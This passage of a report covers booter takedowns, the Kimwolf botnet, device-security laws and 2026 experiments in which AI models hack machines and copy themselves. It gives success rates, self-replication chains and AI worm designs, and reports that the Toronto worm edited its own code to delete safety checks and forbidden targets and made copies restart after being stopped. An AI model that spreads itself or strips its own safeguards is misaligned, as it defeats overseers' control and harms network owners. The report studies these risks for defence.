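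| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Second Mirai sentencing and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues concluded that broad disruption works best and that court cases have no consistent effect. The drop after the Mirai sentencing was the deepest of the five, but it varied a lot between countries, and other events were disturbing the market at the time. Courts sentenced several other booter operators in those years without any measurable drop in attacks.

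One weakness of the method is that the researchers found the drops first and then looked for events to explain them, without a comparison group that the police had left alone. The 13 weeks after HackForums closed its section also include an international operation in December 2016, in which police arrested 34 people, so the closure may not explain the whole drop. Differences between countries do support a causal link. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, probably because booter users were taking revenge.

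The cheapest measure may have been an advertising campaign. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that warned people searching for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Growth in attacks on British addresses stopped during the campaign and resumed a few months later, while attacks on American addresses kept climbing. Researchers who studied the campaign argue that many customers thought buying an attack was more or less legal. The adverts therefore relied on an existing ban, but they worked by telling people about it and didn't require any arrests.

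Later police operations had weaker results. *Taking Down Booters*, a post by the Cambridge researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that a wave of takedowns in December 2022 cut attacks by 20 to 40% for about six weeks, after which they recovered and in some data passed their earlier level. A second wave in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect, and the two biggest booters survived both. Anh Vu, Ben Collier and four others wrote the underlying study and presented it at USENIX Security in 2025, according to FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025).

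These figures count attacks, mostly attacks bounced off other people's servers. They don't count infected devices. Collier and colleagues noticed that the booters' own attack totals kept growing from March 2019 while the bounced attacks levelled off, and they believe sellers were moving to botnets. So some of the measured success may have been a change of method. The customers who stayed away were also casual buyers, whereas people who build botnets, like Mirai's creators, have more invested and are harder to put off.

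### Kimwolf

Kimwolf, the largest recent botnet of home devices, reached equipment that ordinary routers should have protected. It has been active since at least August 2025 and mostly infects unofficial Android TV boxes, which people buy to stream video. The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB* (2026) reports that the security firm Synthient counted more than two million infections, most of them in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. Clubic's *Kimwolf, le botnet qui cible votre TV, mais aussi votre box internet* gives a lower count of 1.8 million, from the Chinese firm XLab, and ImmuniWeb's *Suspected operator of the KimWolf botnet arrested in Canada* gives over one million.

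Like Nimda in 2001, Kimwolf needed only one way past the outer defences. It got past the routers through residential proxy services, companies that rent out household internet connections so that customers' traffic appears to come from an ordinary home. KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* (2026) says that more than a thousand models of unsanctioned TV box come with proxy software installed at the factory. Kimwolf's operators used the proxy services to reach devices inside the home, and at least 67% of the devices in the botnet accepted commands without a password.

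The botnet's attacks reached 29.7 terabits a second, nearly fifty times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs's website. Its operators also rented the devices to other criminals. Anthropic has estimated how much AI that many devices could run.

The most useful fix came from IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy provider whose network Kimwolf relied on heavily. On 27 December 2025, it changed its service to stop customers reaching devices on the local networks behind its connections. This didn't require anyone to update a TV box, but the boxes remained insecure and other proxy companies had similar weaknesses.

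KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that on 19 March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the online infrastructure of Kimwolf and three rival botnets, which together had compromised more than three million devices. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), he faces charges in Canada and one US count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries a maximum of ten years in prison. The allegations had not been tried as of late May. According to the complaint, he did little to separate his real and criminal identities, so his arrest, like those of Morris and Sasser's author, may be weak evidence of how police would fare against a careful operator. KrebsOnSecurity had named him in February, and it reports that he kept threatening the researchers who had helped to identify him.

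Kimwolf's operators had prepared for a seizure. In December 2025, after losing servers several times, they began storing the addresses of their control servers on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger copied across so many computers that police can't simply take it offline. *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reported in August that a seventh version of the botnet had been running since February, before both the seizure and the arrest. The police action removed servers and a suspect, but the insecure boxes remained open to anyone who could reach them.

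### Banning the sale of insecure devices

If owners can't patch a device and police can't find its attackers, governments can still ban its sale. Such a law combines a ban with stronger defences, and a company that sells cameras in shops is easier to find than a worm's author because it has an address and assets.

California's connected-device law, Senate Bill 327, took effect on 1 January 2020. It requires manufacturers to give each device "reasonable" security features suited to what it does. A device that people can log in to from outside the home network meets that standard if each unit has its own password or makes the user set a new one before first use. The law doesn't require updates. It exempts companies that only buy finished devices and put their own brand on them, and it leaves enforcement to public lawyers such as the state's attorney general.

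The UK's rules, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, have applied since 29 April 2024. They ban universal or easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices. Manufacturers must publish a contact for reporting flaws and say how long they will supply security updates, but the law sets no minimum period. Importers and retailers have duties too, and fines can reach £10 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The rules exclude most laptops and desktop computers, as well as products such as smart meters and medical devices that have their own rules.

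The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU and requires secure default settings, no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale, and free security updates, normally for at least five years. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and from 11 December 2027 they must meet the security requirements. Products that reach the market before the second date are exempt from those requirements unless they are substantially modified later, but the reporting duty still covers them.

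A ban on shared passwords would have removed the weakness that the first version of Mirai exploited. It wouldn't have fixed the router flaw behind the November outbreak, which needed a patch. It would also have done little about Kimwolf, because a rule requiring unique passwords doesn't obviously apply to a box that requires no password. California's general standard might cover such a box, and the EU's requirement for secure defaults should from December 2027.

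Unbranded imports are the hardest products to regulate. The British and European rules apply to importers as well as manufacturers, but a household can order a TV box directly from a foreign seller with no local office or assets for a regulator to pursue. Customs checks and pressure on online marketplaces may help more than fines. The countries with the most Mirai and Kimwolf infections are also outside all three jurisdictions. Large manufacturers may sell the same safer model everywhere to save money, but makers of unbranded boxes have little reason to.

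New rules also take years to change which devices households use. If households replaced a fifth of their old devices each year, about half would still be in use after three years, and a worm that relied on them would spread at about half its original speed. Techzine's *Kimwolf botnet affects 2 million Android devices* repeats the advice that owners should wipe or destroy infected TV boxes. None of the three laws requires anyone to collect the insecure devices that companies sold before it applied.

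## The AI worms built in laboratories in 2026

The criminals who reused Mirai's source code had to add new ways of breaking into devices by hand. In 2026 two research teams gave that work to AI models. Palisade Research published its experiment in May, and a group led from the University of Toronto followed in June. Both teams set up the target machines themselves and planted the weaknesses in them.

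### The baseline from 2025

Earlier tests had mostly measured the separate skills that replication requires. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers four: obtaining computing power and other resources, getting a model's weights out of wherever they are kept, installing them on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds about once in fifteen tries scores 50%.

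A model's scores on separate steps are a poor guide to whether it can complete them all in sequence. A model with a 50% chance of success at each of four steps completes all four only about 6% of the time. In another 2025 experiment that Air and colleagues cite, an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the destination machine. Air and colleagues believe they were the first to have a model break into a machine, copy itself there in full and produce a copy that could do the same.

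### Palisade's chain of copies

Each Palisade run used two simulated machines on one server, one holding the agent and the other running a web application with a single planted weakness. The agent received one written instruction to break in and install a working model, then worked without human help. The team tracked eight milestones, and a run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Air and colleagues carried out more than 1,000 runs, using four kinds of weakness and 22 wordings of the instruction.

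The table gives the results for the first target. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Model it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copy, all runs | Working copy, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 27% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 7% | 19% |
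| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 72% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 15% | 33% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Air and colleagues quote the last column, which is the relevant one when the attacker is a criminal who can reword a request or remove the refusals from an open-weight model. The samples are small, so the gap between the two best Qwen models could be chance. The Claude family's rise from 6% to 81% in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 is too large to be chance.

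Most of that rise came from newer models being better at installing the copy. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 and produced 29. On targets this easy, even the older Claude models could break in, but they lacked the skill to move a very large file and get a model running on an unfamiliar machine.

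The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so the team had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can break in and set up another model, and the team treats it as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. Using Qwen also limits how far a chain of copies would go, because Opus 4.6 leaves behind a copy of Qwen, which would have only Qwen's abilities when it attacked the next machine.

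To test whether copies could keep spreading, the team started new runs from machines the model had already taken over, each time against a different weakness. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first machine, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. A copy that fails can try again, though, and ten independent attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals limited copying at the third machine, where the model declined 327 of 421 runs, but Air and colleagues found them inconsistent.

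The researchers also ran one chain outside the simulated setting, on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Given a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from the first machine to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working when the team ended the experiment. One successful chain isn't enough to estimate how often such chains would fail.

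Real targets would be harder to attack, because each test application stored login details for the whole machine, which real ones rarely do, and the instruction named the target. Outside the laboratory, a model would have to find servers that were reachable, badly protected and equipped with large GPUs. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle for now. The experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the study as a glimpse of where hacking tools are heading, not as rogue AI breaking loose.

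### The Toronto worm

The Toronto team made its worm find its own targets. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company network called FakeCorp, with 33 machines. Twenty-five ran Linux, four ran Windows, and four were small devices, including a printer and a camera. The team planted at least one weakness in each machine, taken from public lists of the flaws and mistakes that real attackers exploit. The worm began on one machine, with no information about the others.

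The team ran one open-weight model, released in 2025, which they have not named, on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Earlier assessors had judged models of this size too weak to be a serious threat, but Guan and colleagues suspected that small models mainly lacked knowledge and could reason well enough. So they built a harness that supplied reference material when the model needed it, kept notes on what had failed, and handled repetitive steps with ready-made tools. They withheld most of the details.

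Each of the 15 trials ran for seven days without human input. Because the worm could alter its own records, the researchers also checked every machine from outside. On average, the worm correctly identified the weaknesses of 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and installed a running copy of itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies, reaching about five generations on average and a maximum of seven in two trials.

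The worm took over 23.1 of the network's 33 machines on average, or 70.0%. Guan and colleagues write in their introduction that it exploited 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats the number, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of machines whose weakness the worm had identified. The team's 61.8% figure for copies is a share of all 33 machines, so the matching figure for takeovers is 70.0%.

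That figure is also more reliable, because the researchers confirmed takeovers by inspecting the machines but used another AI model to judge whether the worm had identified a weakness correctly. It is still approximate. A setup mistake made one machine impossible to break into in ten of the trials, and the team's counts for individual machines add up to 22.5 takeovers per trial instead of 23.1.

The worm got this far by trying repeatedly. Guan and colleagues report that 44% of individual attempts succeeded, but their counts for each machine add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The higher figure probably leaves out attempts in which the model never found the weakness. The worm broke into some machines almost every time. It broke into two others only once in about fifty attempts, including one with the flaw behind the 2017 breach at Equifax, the American credit-reporting company.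 In two-thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable method but wrote a badly formed command, a mistake that better models should make less often.

### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The harness gave the model published descriptions of these flaws, and the model gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). A worm of this kind can therefore exploit flaws that nobody knew about when its author released it, if it can get the published information.

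Guan and colleagues say that the worm could do this within hours of a flaw becoming public, but their trials support a narrower claim. For two of the three flaws, the model received publicly available attack instructions and had to make them work on the target machine. The trials did not measure how soon after publication the worm could have done this, or how well it would have done with only a short security notice.

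### Borrowed computing power

In the Toronto design, copies on weak machines such as printers send their questions to a copy on a machine with a GPU, so a few powerful machines can support many others. The victims supply the computing power, so the attacker pays nothing for it. Nicolas Papernot, who led the project, told AFP that such a worm makes small targets worth attacking. In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), he says a corner coffee shop or a rarely used laptop in a basement could be used to launch attacks on more interesting targets.

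However, the 15 main trials did not fully test this arrangement. The team ran them all at once and didn't have enough real GPUs for the five machines that were supposed to have them, so every copy used a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside FakeCorp. In a separate test of installation, the worm started with full control of a GPU machine and set up the model and a running copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

In the main trials, each copy passed its questions back along the chain to the first infected machine, which forwarded them to the shared pool. Switching off that machine would have cut every other copy off from the model. This weakens the team's claim that the worm has no single point whose removal would stop it, although the design does let copies switch between GPU machines if one goes down.

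The worm took about five days to reach half the network and made about three new copies a day over the week. It was much slower than Slammer because it made hundreds of requests to the model for each machine. At first it spread at a roughly steady rate instead of accelerating as the epidemic equation predicts, probably because all its copies shared the same GPUs, much as Slammer's copies ended up competing for bandwidth. Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten the five days, but they acknowledge that the worm might spread more slowly if an attacker started with only one GPU.

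### Why one patch isn't enough

An ordinary worm has a fixed list of ways into a machine, and it can't enter once the owner has closed them all. WannaCry relied on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched months before, so it couldn't use that flaw on machines with the patch installed. An AI worm can try whatever weaknesses it finds on each machine, so if the owner closes one, it can still try the others.

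Suppose there are ten independent weaknesses, and each exists on 10% of machines. A worm that can use only one of them can reach 10% of machines. A worm that can use all ten can enter any machine that has at least one. The chance that a machine has none is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%, so the worm can reach 65%. In general, if there are n weaknesses and each exists on a share p of machines:

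reach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If owners removed one weakness from every machine in the world, the ordinary worm that relied on it could no longer spread. The AI worm would still have nine weaknesses to use, and its reach would fall from 65% to 61%. To bring its reach down to 10%, owners would have to remove nine of the ten weaknesses completely, or reduce each from 10% of machines to about 1%.

Real weaknesses tend to cluster, because a neglected computer usually has several. In the extreme case, all ten sit on the same 10% of machines. The AI worm then reaches only those machines, but removing one weakness everywhere protects none of them, because each still has nine others. Defenders would do better to find the neglected machines and replace them or take them off the network. Real networks probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and both support Papernot's point that no single fix will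 stop such a worm.

The flaw that WannaCry used was on one of FakeCorp's 33 machines, so a worm limited to that flaw could have infected only that machine. The AI worm took over that machine in 8 of the 15 trials, so patching it would have saved about half a machine per trial on average. According to the team's inventory, fixing every published software flaw would have closed the planned route to full control on 15 machines, which accounted for 47% of the takeovers.

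The planned routes on the other 18 machines relied on reused passwords, missing login checks, careless permissions and errors in a particular application. Vendors' patches would not have closed most of these routes. An owner who had installed every update could therefore still have lost about 12 machines in a week, assuming the worm was equally successful on the unpatched machines. Safer defaults and separate passwords matter more against this kind of worm than they did against Slammer.

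### How far the laboratory is from a real network

Guan and colleagues say FakeCorp favoured the worm in several ways. Every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and nobody was trying to stop the worm. The model broke into many kinds of weak machine in the trials, but the team says this doesn't show that it could find a few weak machines among many well-kept ones, or survive on a network with active defenders.

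How much this matters depends partly on how long the worm spends on machines it cannot enter. If only one machine in ten were open, and the worm spent the same time on each machine, it would make about two copies in a week instead of twenty. A worm that could quickly recognise closed machines would make more copies.

Several security professionals have made the same objection from experience. Trevor Horwitz, chief information security officer at the security company TrustNet, told TechTarget that "real enterprise networks are messy", with inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools that hinder a worm. He expects attackers to use AI first for parts of an attack, such as choosing targets or writing deceptive messages. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote the main study of Mirai, raised a related objection to a later AI experiment. He said in Engadget's *What happens when AI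 starts self-replicating?* that it used an emulated network and a trivial way in. That criticism fits Palisade's experiment well but Toronto's less well, because FakeCorp contained many different weaknesses, including famous real ones, and the worm usually failed to exploit some of them.

Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, calls AI systems "unpredictable and clumsy" in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) and says that their odd behaviour can set off defences. The Toronto results support this, since the worm failed about 44 times in each trial and any of those failures might have raised an alarm on a monitored network. But Lahav also expects AI to improve, and he advises companies to use it to patch as many flaws as they can.

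The worm was noisy partly because Guan and colleagues chose not to give it any means of hiding. They point out that an attacker could direct the same model to cover its tracks. Even without such instructions, in two trials the worm set its copies to restart after somebody stopped them. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it in time. The trials lasted seven days, and the median company takes ten days to notice an intrusion.

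Defenders only have to remove copies faster than the worm makes them, so Papernot went further than his own results when he said, as The Star reports, that defence would require "a perfectly secure system". People can keep up with about three new copies a day if they notice the worm early and repair each machine as well as cleaning it, though nobody could have kept up with Slammer. The margin will shrink if the worm speeds up, and a worm on many networks at once would make far more than three copies a day.

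During the project, the researchers accidentally packed a file of administrator passwords into the worm, and it spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours they shut down the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords. It spread through the network again because the cleaned machines were still open to infection, like the Mirai cameras whose owners restarted them without changing the password. The researchers left this trial out of their averages.

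There is not yet much evidence about real-world damage. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed experts about a related danger, that AI could help moderately skilled people write attack code that only elite hackers can write now. If that ability became widely available, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 would roughly triple. Guan and colleagues put the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 worm, at more than $10 billion. The survey measures expert opinion about people using AI to write worms, not whether a worm that carries its own model would succeed.

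### What the Toronto team recommends

Most of the team's countermeasures strengthen defences, starting with detection, because defences work no matter who released the worm. The prototype contacted its copies over unusual channels, added its own login keys to the machines it controlled, and tried stolen passwords on one machine after another. Defenders can monitor networks for all three, though Guan and colleagues warn that a real attacker might avoid them. The Hacker News (2026) suggests also looking for AI models running on machines where nobody expected them, which may be harder to hide. It also advises owners to separate GPU servers from the rest of the network, so that one captured server can't supply computing power to every infected printer and laptop.

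The team also wants owners to find their own weaknesses before a worm does, using AI tools that probe a network much as the worm would, and suggests adapting the prototype for that job. Owners then need automatic ways to check that a flaw is real and that its patch works, and forecasts of when a patch will arrive, so they know how long they will be exposed. David Lie, a Toronto professor who reviewed the paper but did not work on the worm, made the same case in Mogensen's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (2026), calling attack and repair by AI "mirrors of each other". In U of T Engineering News' *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* (2026), Papernot advises ordinary users to install updates, use strong passwords and turn on multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login.

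The remaining technical measures limit how far a worm can go once it is inside a network. Under a zero-trust design, machines check identity and permission for every request, even one from another machine on the same network. Segmentation divides a network into zones with barriers between them. Removing unneeded software leaves fewer things to attack. These measures don't depend on knowing which weakness the worm will use, so they suit an AI worm better than patching one flaw at a time.

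Segmentation could greatly reduce a worm's spread. If FakeCorp had consisted of three sealed zones of 11 machines, and the worm had copied itself to the same 62% of the zone where it started, it would have reached about 7 machines instead of 20. It might have reached even fewer, because five of the 33 machines were designed to be entered with a password from elsewhere, and some zones might have had no GPU. On their laboratory's website, Guan and colleagues say that even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach, but they did not run a trial to measure the effect.

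The project did test isolation in another way. The researchers kept the worm off the internet with controls that ran outside the simulated machines, where the worm had no access. They also put some safety checks inside the worm's own code. Several times, after running into trouble or picking a forbidden target, the model edited that code to remove a check or take an address off the forbidden list. The outside controls held throughout, but the worm showed no ability to attack them, and a stronger model would test them harder. The same lesson applies to companies. Whoever takes over a machine also controls the security software on it, so the most important barriers should run somewhere else.

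Guan and colleagues also propose rules for researchers. They want independent experts to review containment plans for such experiments, with minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown. They also want shared guidelines on which details to publish and which to release only to vetted colleagues. Like prohibition and unlike hardening, these rules would restrict making and sharing dangerous software, but they would rely on professional standards instead of courts for enforcement.

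Palisade published its code and instructions, while the Toronto team kept its code private and is setting up a way for qualified researchers to request it. Withholding the harness may slow imitators, since the Toronto team credits it with most of the worm's ability. No AI company could have stopped the worm by closing an account, because the model inside it has been free to download since 2025. Investigators can still look for a person, because a human has to launch such a worm, as Papernot stressed to The Standard.

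## Anthropic's test of AI replication on cheap home devices

Both laboratory worms relied on powerful GPUs, which are expensive and much scarcer than badly protected home devices. A worm that could run on television boxes like those in the Kimwolf botnet could spread to millions more machines. On 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small AI models may be only months away from this. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, doubling in number every few days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

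Anthropic ran three main experiments. No small model copied itself from one cheap device to another in any of them, so Anthropic's argument combines separate results and assumes further progress.

### A model split over fifteen television boxes

The team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and linked them on a local network to see whether such devices could run a capable model at all. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, which is generous for these products according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. They used Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google with about 26 billion weights. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 13 gigabytes, too much for any single box. The researchers split it into pieces, called shards, and the boxes passed their partial results to one another.

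Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly 18 words a minute. Boxes in separate homes would be slower, because each would wait longer for messages from the others.

Zhou and Freeman calculated that at this speed, a botnet as big as Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with each copy using 15 of its two million boxes. The copies' combined output would match only about 40 of Nvidia's older H100 data-centre GPUs. At the rental prices Air and colleagues quoted, an attacker could hire that much computing power for a few hundred dollars an hour at most. Somebody who just wants to run AI therefore has little reason to hijack two million boxes, except that no cloud company could cut off their access.

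### A small model on unfamiliar machines

A worm that carries a model also has to get it running on whatever machine it reaches. Zhou and Freeman tested whether Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, could do this on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The author of an ordinary worm, by contrast, has to prepare a version for each kind of machine in advance.

The machines included small Nvidia boards, Apple computers, Xeon servers, a gaming PC and one of Google's AI chips. Most of these are far more powerful than a television box, so the result is better evidence that a small model can work out how to use an unfamiliar machine than that it can run on a cheap one. The team also let copies of a model pass notes to later copies, and Engadget reports that these got better at the job.

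### GLM-5.2 and eight emulated devices

The last experiment most resembled a worm. The team set up eight machines in Google's cloud, each imitating an Android device, and started an agent that had to move from one to the next and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

A worm would be much less successful in real homes, because the researchers left every test device open to commands without a password. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes them calling the result an "upper bound on real-world success". Many real devices are this open, including most of those in the Kimwolf botnet, but the experiment provides no evidence about how the agent would handle a device that required a password.

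GLM-5.2 also never ran on the devices it spread across. Its 744 billion weights take up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and directed the work from there. On each device it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Switching off the server would have stopped the process, just as switching off the first infected machine would have cut off the copies in Toronto's main trials. Zhou and Freeman foresee a worm with no off switch, but they haven't built one.

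No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but couldn't make good use of this option. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence.

Splitting GLM-5.2 over television boxes would do little to solve this. The weights alone would fill the memory of more than 250 boxes, so even two million boxes could hold fewer than 8,000 copies. Each copy would presumably run far more slowly than Gemma did.

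### How fast could a slow replicator grow?

Nobody has timed a worm on television boxes, so Zhou and Freeman estimated its speed from the number of tokens models needed to set themselves up in the tests and the rate at which the boxes produced tokens. Setting up a new copy would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. At 0.39 tokens a second, Gemma's range corresponds to 100,000 to 210,000 tokens per copy, if all that time is spent producing tokens.

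To grow from one copy to 133,000, a worm has to double 17 times, since 2 multiplied by itself 17 times is about 131,000. If each copy sets up one other in each period, then:

17 × 71 hours ≈ 50 days

17 × 150 hours ≈ 106 days

With Qwen's shorter times, the same growth would take 20 to 36 days, if that model could do the job. Tom's Hardware calculates, roughly correctly, that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take one agent about 6,300 years. That doesn't make the worm impractical, because a worm that doubles divides the work among more and more copies.

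Because it grows exponentially, the worm would also stay small for most of that time. Halfway through, after 25 to 53 days, it would have about 365 copies on 5,500 boxes scattered around the world. Defenders would have weeks to act, but very little to detect at first.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that every copy quickly finds 15 more open boxes and that no box ever drops out. Losing boxes would hurt this worm more than an ordinary botnet, because a copy needs all of its pieces to run. If one box in twenty were unplugged, restarted or disconnected during a set-up period, the chance that all 15 of a copy's boxes stayed up would be 0.95^15, or 46%, so more than half the copies would be interrupted. A better-designed worm could keep spare boxes and save its progress, but each copy would then need more boxes and more traffic. Open boxes would also become harder to find as the worm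 used them up and other botnets competed for them.

The worm could also spread much faster than estimated. The model spends most of the 71 to 150 hours working out what to do. Once a copy had found a way to install itself on a common type of box, it could save the steps as an ordinary script and use the model only when something unexpected happened. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid of this kind. Delivering the weights would then be the slow part. Uploading 13 gigabytes over a home connection at 20 megabits a second takes about an hour and a half, so 17 doublings would take about a day.

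Better hardware would help the worm too. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions security cameras and video-conferencing equipment that now come with chips designed to run small AI models. The worm also wouldn't have to put a model on every device it took over.

By the epidemic equation, a Gemma worm that took 71 to 150 hours per copy would die out if defenders broke up the average copy within about three to six days. The equivalent deadline for Slammer was 12 seconds. An internet provider looking for the worm could meet a three-day deadline, but few households would notice a slow television box in that time. If the worm used saved scripts, the deadline would shrink to an hour or two.

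### Why gigabytes of weights help defenders

The Slammer worm fitted into one small message, but a worm that carries a model has to send gigabytes to each new group of devices. Tom's Hardware expects this traffic, together with the messages between the parts of a split model, to make the worm very easy to detect. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's researchers suggest looking for very large transfers to newly infected devices and for traffic between machines that don't normally communicate.

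Large downloads are the weaker clue on a television box, because a 13-gigabyte model divided among 15 boxes comes to less than one gigabyte each, and an evening of streamed video can use more than that. The worm could also get its weights from a public website that hosts models. This would look like any other download, but the website's owner could then notice and refuse.

Traffic between television boxes in unrelated homes has fewer innocent explanations. It would also continue for as long as the model ran, because the boxes have to exchange results for every token. But a provider would still have to distinguish it from the traffic of the proxy software that many of these boxes also run.

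The worm could hide by sending less, but then it would spread more slowly. If it limited each box to 100 megabytes a day, delivering the weights would take about nine days per copy and add nearly five months to the 17 doublings. Sending everything at once would make it stand out in the provider's records. Anthropic's researchers think this trade-off favours defenders, but that would be true only where somebody checks those records. Few providers have a commercial reason to do so for a customer whose connection still works.

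### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman forecast when small models will have the necessary ability, not when an outbreak will happen. Their standard was GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that completed the test. They estimated when models with 30 billion weights or fewer would match it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman think small models that can spread their own weights may be possible soon after that.

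GLM-5.2 may be too high or too low a standard. It was the only open-weight model that passed, so the minimum ability needed could lie anywhere between it and the best model that failed, and a lower minimum would bring the date forward. But the test had no locked devices, and a worm on real networks would need more ability than the test required. A general score is also only a rough guide to one skill, because two models with the same score may differ a lot in how often they make mistakes over a long technical task, which is where the small models failed. A model that matched GLM-5.2 would still need days to set up each copy on television boxes, unless it needed fewer tokens.

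Outside experts took the forecast seriously but were less sure of the date. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments. He told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic's staff probably know things about current research that he doesn't. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* reports that Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers the scenario possible and worth studying, but its probability unknown.

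These are opinions, not new tests, so they don't confirm or refute the forecast, which runs to the end of December. The obvious check would be to repeat the eight-device experiment with a new model of 30 billion weights or fewer, without a larger model directing it.

### Old defences for a new worm

Anthropic's main emergency measure is quarantine by internet providers. A provider that detected an infection would tell the customer, limit the connection to a short list of approved websites, and redirect any other browsing to cleaning instructions. Schneier discussed a similar idea in 2010. Engadget reports that providers used quarantine against Mirai "to great effect", which fits the steep falls in infections on a few networks in early 2017.

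Quarantine suits this worm unusually well because it doesn't depend on the owner noticing anything, and a provider that cut off one home could disable a copy spread over 15 homes. If providers found even 5% of infected boxes in each set-up period, they would interrupt more than half the copies, by the same arithmetic as for boxes that people unplug. However, a box that is only cleaned will soon be infected again, as the restarted Mirai cameras were, and many unofficial boxes have no maker who will supply a fix.

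For the longer term, Anthropic recommends rules for manufacturers, including requirements to provide automatic updates, support devices for longer and stop using default passwords. It cites the British ban on easily guessed passwords as a model. But the emulated devices in the researchers' test, like most of Kimwolf's boxes, required no password, so the ban might not have covered them.

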